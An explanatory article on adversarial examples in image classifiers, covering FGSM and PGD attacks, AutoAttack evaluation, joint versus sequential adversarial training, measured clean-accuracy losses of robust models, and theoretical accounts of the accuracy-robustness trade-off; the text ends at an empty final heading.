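# The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness, and joint versus sequential adversarial training

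## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two training orders

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An image classifier (a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, often with high confidence, while a person sees no difference. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have worked on defences ever since.

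The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Networks trained this way resist attacks much better but usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that their accuracy on ordinary inputs is on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark, than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A developer who wants both accuracy and robustness can train for both in every step, or for one and then the other.

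### How many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose it takes 100 input values, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1 and adds up the results. A positive score means "cat", a negative score means "dog", and a certain picture scores +0.5. An attacker may move each input value by at most 0.06, a limit that the literature writes as ε (epsilon). Lowering one value by 0.06 takes only 0.006 off the score. But the attacker can lower all 100 at once:

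```
largest shift = ε × weight × number of inputs = 0.06 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.6
```

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.1, so the prediction changes from cat to dog. If some weights were negative, the attacker would raise those inputs instead of lowering them, and the total shift would be the same.

Random noise of the same size is nearly harmless. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.06, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.06, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. With more inputs, the attacker can make smaller changes to each one. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and with the same weights and starting score, the attacker could flip the decision by changing each value by less than 0.002. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), that is less than half the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

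Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The paper then argues that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly around any given input. This argument is less secure, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an input to its adversarial version and found that the network behaved markedly less linearly along it than in random directions. The account is exact for linear models and a good intuition for deep networks, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

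### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may replace the whole image, so every claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, represent the permitted changes to an image x as the set of all valid images z whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Any z in that set that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example.

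An attack budget requires a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move independently by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which allows a larger change in a few places if the attacker leaves the others alone. Papers write the same ℓ∞ budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 8, depending on how they scale pixels. The sets of changes allowed under these norms are a convention. Rotating an image slightly can also fool a network, and neither norm measures that change well. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, treat the right choice of set as dependent on the application.

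Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so the figure is meaningful only if that attack is named.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. ImageNet, in its usual form, has well over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took 186 robust models, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also has a CIFAR-10 track with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Some of the older work uses MNIST, a much easier dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

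The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, used for the benchmark figures, the attacker has the network's design and all its weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network with and without this access. The network classified 86.0% of the adversarial images correctly when they were built on a separate, ordinarily trained copy, but only 45.8% when they were built on the robust network itself.

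### One PGD attack, step by step

No formula gives the worst permitted change for a deep network, so the attacker has to search for it using the loss, a number L that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

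The simplest attack based on this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size s and recomputes the gradient each time:

```
x_next = project( x_now + s · sign( gradient of L(x_now, y; θ) with respect to x_now ) )
```

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and s = 2 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 255. With that ε, an attack can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

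1. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget, say 123. Every other pixel value gets its own random start.
2. The network processes the image, and the backward pass returns the sign of the gradient for this value. Suppose it is positive, so that a brighter pixel means a higher loss.
3. The value moves up by 2, to 125.
4. The projection checks the budget. 125 lies inside it, so nothing happens. If the sign stays positive, the next steps lead to 127 and then to 129, and there the projection pulls the value back to 128.

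All the pixel values move together, and the cycle runs for a fixed number of steps. The attack succeeds if the network mislabels the final image. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

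### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

The accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network fell as the attack got stronger, from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as robustness, so it is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender would have to show that no attack can succeed.

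Some defences suffer from gradient masking, in which rounding, randomness or operations with no proper gradient make the gradients useless for guiding an attack. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. With new attacks that worked around the bad gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences they did not break.

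The field responded with a standard test, AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so developers of a defence cannot choose a weak attack or tune a strong one badly. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, while the improved version starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One of the two also replaces the usual loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network produces very large scores. On one CIFAR-10 model with this problem, improved PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images. The full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients. An image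 counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomised components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points. Mądry's network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, only a little below its 20-step PGD score, so his group's conjecture about PGD held fairly well for its own network, but not for many of the others.

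AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test, can also overestimate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every class a "dummy" twin, steers attacked images into the twin and then counts the twin as the original class. AutoAttack only pushes an image out of its true class, so the image often lands in the twin and still counts as correct. An attack that pushes images away from both classes cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack remains the common standard for conventional classifiers. Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Occasionally both are available. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, the proven minimum was 93.32% and the AutoAttack figure was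 93.96%.

### The min-max objective and one training update

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Mądry and colleagues changed the target to the average loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

```
min over θ of  E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(x + δ, y; θ) ]
```

Here E stands for the average over the data and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, the network would be right on nearly every input whatever the attacker did within the budget. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the procedure as a short loop, which in outline runs:

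```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ = zero, or random values between −ε and +ε
    repeat K times:
        δ = δ + s · sign( gradient of L(x + δ, y; θ) with respect to δ )
        δ = clip( δ, −ε, +ε )
    θ = θ − learning rate · gradient of L(x + δ, y; θ) with respect to θ
```

In each update, PGD first builds an attacked copy of every image in the batch while the weights stay fixed. The network then takes an ordinary training step on those copies, using the original labels, and the copies are discarded. PGD has to start over when the same image comes up again, because the weights have changed and so has the worst attack on them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that a training step taken at the true worst case lowers the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, but the loss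 on attacked inputs still fell steadily in their experiments.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because of its inner loop. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven PGD steps, about seven times as long. The paper proposes a variant that needs less computation because it uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the image.

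Wong and colleagues returned to single-step FGSM. Their network trained on plain FGSM examples reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% under PGD, because it had learned to resist only the attack used in training. Starting each FGSM attack from a random point and using a slightly longer step raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%, after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, so the faster single-step method produced a somewhat less robust network.

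### Adversarial-only, joint and sequential training

The loop above is adversarial-only training. It uses the clean image only as the starting point for the attack, not in the loss. Its objective is the unmodified min-max expression.

Joint training keeps a clean term in every update, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

```
min over θ of  E[ w · L(x, y; θ) + (1 − w) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]
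```

Goodfellow and colleagues used this form in 2014, with w = 0.5 and FGSM as the attack. On MNIST, the error rate on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger version of the network, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% without adversarial training to 17.9% with it. These results predate PGD and provide little evidence about stronger attacks. Including a clean term also doesn't guarantee clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues mixed unaltered images into the training batches and still saw accuracy decline as the attack grew stronger. Later methods, such as TRADES, use a different second term that penalises the network when an attack changes its output.

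Sequential training splits the work into stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, write it as one training run nested inside another. Unfolded, it reads:

```
θ₁ = Train( clean loss,     starting from θ₀, for T₀ epochs )
θ₂ = Train( attacked loss,  starting from θ₁, for T₁ epochs )
```

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Swapping the two losses reverses the order, so robust training comes first and clean training second. Robust fine-tuning is also sequential. Often, someone else has already done the clean stage on a different and much larger dataset, and the developer then adds adversarial training on the task at hand.

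The three approaches differ in how they set the weight w. Adversarial-only training keeps it at 0, joint training keeps it between 0 and 1, and clean-first sequential training sets it to 1 for the first T₀ epochs and then to 0. Some methods fall between these approaches. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually to its target instead of switching suddenly. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) starts from a clean-trained network and then applies a combined loss, so it begins like sequential training but is closer to joint training after that.

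The terms used in the literature do not match these distinctions. Mądry and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean training on attacked inputs alone. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) use it to mean training on an equal mix of clean and attacked loss. Two results called "adversarial training" may therefore come from different objectives, and only the formula or the code shows which one was used.

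Much of the published evidence for sequential training does not come from comparisons with joint training. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, replaced the early part of adversarial training with clean training and cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 without losing accuracy, but their baseline was PGD training on attacked inputs alone. Ngnawé and colleagues compared their ε ramp with fine-tuning at a fixed ε, which is also adversarial-only. The main baseline of Wang and colleagues is adversarial-only too, although they also put a clean stage before TRADES and compared the result with TRADES from scratch. That comparison tests whether a clean start helps a joint method, but not whether sequential training beats joint training.

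Sequential training includes updates on clean inputs, unlike adversarial-only training. If a sequential method performs better, the gain could come from the order of the stages or from the clean inputs, which joint training also uses. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with a joint baseline trained on the same data with the same computing budget and tested with the same attack.

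## How much accuracy robust models lose

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same network reaches with ordinary training. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% therefore can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by 2 points or 10. In July 2026, Bunzel collected the missing figures for the 186 RobustBench models. A model's accuracy gap is its clean accuracy minus that of a non-robust reference, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate.

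VanillaBench compares the accuracy of robust models with several references. Three come from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results: the best model on each dataset, the median model, and the median of the top ten. Another is the best model available in the year the robust model came out. The last is an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one where no published figure exists. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

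| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best model | Gap to median model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Ten most robust: gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −21.21 |
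| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −13.06 |

Robust networks are less accurate on clean images, on average, in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the average robust network misclassifies between 12 and 13 of every 100 clean images, compared with about 5 for an ordinary network of similar design. The gap is smallest under the ℓ2 budget, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker attack.

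The ten most robust models on each benchmark lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. But they also tend to be newer and larger, and many had more training data, so this doesn't mean that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy. These ten still trail the best ordinary models by 6 to 21 points. They trail the median ordinary model trained without extra data by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by 15 on CIFAR-100.

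### How the reference changes the answer

On ImageNet the mean gap is either 18 points or 9, depending on the reference. The best ordinary model there, CoCa, reaches 91.0%, but its developers pretrained it on enormous collections of images and text from outside ImageNet, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Much of the 18-point gap therefore reflects scale and data rather than adversarial training. Bunzel also calculated the references without models that used extra data, relying on a label in Papers with Code to identify them. The best model stayed the same on all three datasets, so the filter evidently misses some models trained on outside data.

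The median has a different weakness, because it depends on which models people chose to submit. The ImageNet leaderboard has 105 entries, whose accuracies range from 91.0% down to 38.1% for a model that saw only one or a few examples per class. Matching models by year changes little, because the best ordinary models came out early, in 2019 and 2020 for the CIFAR datasets and in 2022 for ImageNet.

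If a developer has already chosen a network, they need the accuracy gap between standard and adversarially trained models of that same architecture. The gap between a robust model and the most accurate model matters to someone who could deploy any available model and is choosing between them.

### Problems with the architecture matches

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 models, but 94 of these matches are approximations. WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, is common among the robust models but has no published ordinary accuracy. Bunzel therefore used the accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Even WideResNet-28-10, also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, is listed at 96.00%, so Bunzel probably underestimates the accuracy gaps for the largest CIFAR-10 networks.

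On CIFAR-100, the substitute seems to have caused an error. The most robust model on that track has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a gap of −20.21 points, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same study lists WideResNet-28-10 at 80.75%. The largest gap on the track, −34.48 points, is consistent with the same error, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 60.86%, which is 34.48 points below 95.34%. The CIFAR-100 mean of −17.47 points therefore overstates the loss in accuracy.

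The exact matches avoid both problems. Their mean gaps are −7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, −4.04 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, −13.96 on CIFAR-100 and −8.52 on ImageNet. These are the best estimates in the study, although the ℓ2 figure comes from only nine models and the CIFAR-100 figure from ten. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) also supports the ImageNet figure. It trained three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, with and without adversarial training. The ordinary versions reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% accuracy. RobustBench lists the robust versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, so the gaps are 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points. The same group trained both versions, which removes much of the uncertainty of taking a baseline from another paper.

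Even exact architecture matches leave some uncertainty. RobustBench's own ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 94.78% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below Bunzel's reference for that architecture, so differences of about a point between individual models mean little. Many of the newer robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary references did not have. A reference trained with the same images would probably be more accurate, so for those models the measured gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

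A few robust models beat their matched reference, but by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 0.39 points on ImageNet. Under ℓ2, no model with an exact match beats its reference. Some figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. In one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ has a clean accuracy of at most 64%, but the mean in the table is 87.49%. In another, CIFAR-100 models have a clean accuracy of 79 to 95%, but the mean in the table is 66.61%. The tables agree with RobustBench, and all the numbers here come from the tables.

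### Where the leading models stand

When RobustBench was copied in spring 2026, it had no entries newer than 2024, so VanillaBench isn't missing any later models from the leaderboard, but it does miss results published elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures on all three CIFAR tracks with ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer. The table compares these figures with those of the RobustBench leaders.

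| Benchmark and budget | RobustBench leader | Clean / robust accuracy | ViT-L/2: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% / 84.97% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% / 59.68% | – |

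The robust figures for ViT-L/2 are AutoAttack scores, whereas RobustBench ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far. The two measures differ for MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained models. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on all four tracks, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. RobustBench records that an attack adapted to the add-on lowered that figure to 73.10%, and the model fell to second place. On CIFAR-100, the figure dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%. The clean accuracies stay the same, so the correction barely affects Bunzel's gaps, but it is a reason for some caution about the lead of ViT-L/2 until someone tests that model with more than AutoAttack.

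Wu and colleagues report that their model, ViT-L/2, improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 points, but they compared it with an older leader at 71.07%. The gain over the current leader is 1.3 points. Clean accuracy improved more, especially on CIFAR-100, where the gain is 7 points. ViT-L/2 is even more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but it has a different architecture and trained on synthetic images for 10,000 epochs, so this comparison does not show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy. A fair comparison would use the same transformer trained on the same images without attacks. ViT-L/2 still trails the best ordinary models in VanillaBench in clean accuracy, by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

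The top ImageNet model comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which pretrains a transformer by having it reconstruct partly hidden images under attack. It leads the next model by 0.12 points, which is six images out of the 5,000 that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses for its ImageNet tests. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because these often only mask the gradients. Its figures therefore describe only conventional classifiers.

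Ranking by robust accuracy can also place a model below others that balance clean and robust accuracy less well. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a robust classifier, ranks third on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. Most users would presumably prefer it if they have enough compute to run two networks.

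### Why the loss looked tiny in 2016

An early large experiment found almost no loss of accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with and without attacked images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a slightly deeper version of the network. They concluded that adversarial training offered the most security of any known defence for a small loss of accuracy.

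They trained on a variant of FGSM that takes its single step towards the least likely class. They avoided plain FGSM because it uses the correct label, which produces a pattern so regular that a network can learn to read the label from it. Some of their networks scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones.

Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised accuracy against the attack used in training from 27.2% to 74.0%. But when the attacker took several small steps towards the least likely class, the trained network classified only 7.5% of the images correctly at the same budget, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary network. At 16/255, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%. The network had learned to handle one predictable kind of change but remained vulnerable to others within the same budget. It lost little accuracy on unaltered images because it had gained little robustness.

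The weighting of the loss probably helped too. Half of each batch of 32 images was clean, and each attacked image counted only 0.3 times as much as a clean one:

```
weight of the clean images = 16 / (16 + 0.3 × 16) = 0.77
```

In joint training notation, w was about 0.77. But the attack seems to have mattered more than w. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on multi-step attacks, clean accuracy dropped significantly and the models still gained no robustness. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary.

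They also tried training on only clean images for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of roughly 150,000 updates before adding adversarial ones. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, while the longer delays reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%. This is an early test of starting with clean images, but the weak attack limits how far the results apply to modern training.

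Later ImageNet models whose robustness holds up lose more accuracy than the 0.8 points of 2016. Wong and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack, but started it from a random point. RobustBench lists their ResNet-50 at 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.52% on clean images. Their short training schedule may account for part of that 21-point gap. The leading ImageNet models now use better architectures and longer training, and have more than twice that robust accuracy and a much smaller gap, though still well above 0.8 points.

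### Scores that merge the two accuracies

Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into a single number. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, use the ordinary mean and the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR), which is the harmonic mean of the two:

```
NRR = 2 × clean × robust / (clean + robust)
```

For a model with 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack:

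```
mean = (82.09 + 50.72) / 2 = 66.41
NRR  = 2 × 82.09 × 50.72 / (82.09 + 50.72) = 62.70
```

The NRR is lower because a harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two values. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy would have a mean of 47.39 but an NRR of 0, so the NRR is better at exposing models that do well on only one of the two measures. It also gives robust accuracy more weight. For the robust model above, one more point of robust accuracy raises the NRR by about 2.6 times as much as one more point of clean accuracy, whereas the mean treats the two equally. That ratio varies between models, and nobody has chosen it to reflect how serious an error is in practice.

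The two scores can rank models differently. The table shows four methods from Wang and Liu's comparison on CIFAR-10, all using the same small network (PreActResNet-18) and an ℓ∞ budget. The last column shows whether each method meets two targets chosen for illustration, at least 80% clean accuracy and at least 50% robust accuracy.

| Method | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) | Mean | NRR | Meets both targets |
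|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94 | 62.56 | no |
| WA | 83.50% | 49.89% | 66.70 | 62.46 | no |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41 | 62.70 | yes |
| AWP | 81.11% | 50.09% | 65.60 | 61.93 | yes |

WA has a higher mean than ReBAT but a lower NRR. Neither ranking is much use to someone with fixed targets. AWP comes last on both scores yet meets both targets, while KD+SWA has the highest mean and the second-highest NRR but misses the robustness target. Its extra clean accuracy makes up for the shortfall when the score is calculated, but doesn't help in a system that needs 50% robust accuracy. Bunzel keeps the two accuracies separate for a similar reason. A developer with two requirements has to check each one first, and can use a combined score only to choose among the models that meet both.

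## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Robust networks are less accurate on clean images in almost every comparison, but that doesn't show the loss is unavoidable. In some explanations, the conflict comes from the data itself, so no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. In others, such a classifier exists, but the training data, the network or the training method isn't good enough to find it. The difference matters to developers, who can collect more training data or change the training method but usually can't change the task.

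### A task on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

```
x₁                =  y with probability p,  −y with probability 1 − p
x₂ to x_(d+1)     =  normally distributed with mean η · y and variance 1
```

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, because its mean of 0.03 is small compared with its random variation. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

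An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 cannot flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y. The weak features then look exactly as they would in the other class, so the averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, while the classifier that uses the strong feature stays at 95%. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the averaging classifier would still be 97.7% accurate, so the conflict depends on how large the allowed change is compared with the weak features' means.

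Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. Let e_agree be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong and weak features point to the same class, and e_clash its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

```
clean error       =  p · e_agree  +  (1 − p) · e_clash
robust accuracy   ≤  (1 − p) · e_agree  +  p · e_clash
```

The second line holds because an attacked input looks just like a clean input from the other class. If the attacked input's strong feature is right, the matching clean input's strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it labels the attacked input correctly only as often as it mislabels the clean one. A classifier can therefore gain robust accuracy on this task only by making errors on clean inputs.

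If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the clean error is at most δ. Since p is at least 0.5, the right-hand side of the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound:

```
robust accuracy  ≤  δ · p / (1 − p)

p = 0.95, δ = 1%:   0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05  =  19%
```

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy thus has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points. More training data can't raise this limit, because it holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

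When ε is larger than η, adversarial training correctly sets the weight of every weak feature in this task to zero. An attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the absolute size of each weight, while a weak feature raises it by only η times its weight on average, so using the feature does more harm than good. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

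A similar pattern appears in real images with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained on only the most predictive pixels was robust even without adversarial training. Adding less predictive pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

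### Predictive but fragile features

Pixels are the only features a linear classifier has, but a deep network builds its own, and nobody can list them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if some of that correlation survives the worst permitted change:

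```
useful:   E[ y · f(x) ]  >  0
robust:   E[ min over permitted δ of  y · f(x + δ) ]  >  0
```

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify clean images, but an attacker can alter an image to make the feature indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the rebuilt image the original's label. It should contain the features that the robust network used, while any other features come from the random starting image and don't match the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with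 an ordinary network. They then trained new networks and tested them on the unmodified test set, using PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
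| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images from the robust network produced a fairly robust classifier, even though the training used no attacked images. Part of the vulnerability of ordinary networks therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

Another experiment tested whether fragile features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it as the next class in the list, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog received a tiny perturbation towards "frog" and the label "frog". To a person, the whole dataset would look mislabelled. A new network trained on it could learn either that dog shapes mean "frog" or that the faint frog-like pattern does, and these two rules give different answers on ordinary test images. The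 new network assigned 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images to their true class and only 16.2% to the next class, so it had relied mostly on the faint patterns. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy on the true classes was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Gabriel Goh objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the perturbations can also carry a little robust information, which a network could use in the version with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the next-class version controls for this, because its robust features point to the wrong class. When they repeated that version with perturbations from a robust network, the resulting network's accuracy on the true classes fell to 5.8%, and it predicted the next class 65.5% of the time.

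These experiments show that fragile features exist in CIFAR-10 and that networks use them, but not how much accuracy a classifier must lose without them. That depends on whether the robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-dimensional task where they are enough. On that task, ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

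### Whether more data would remove the conflict

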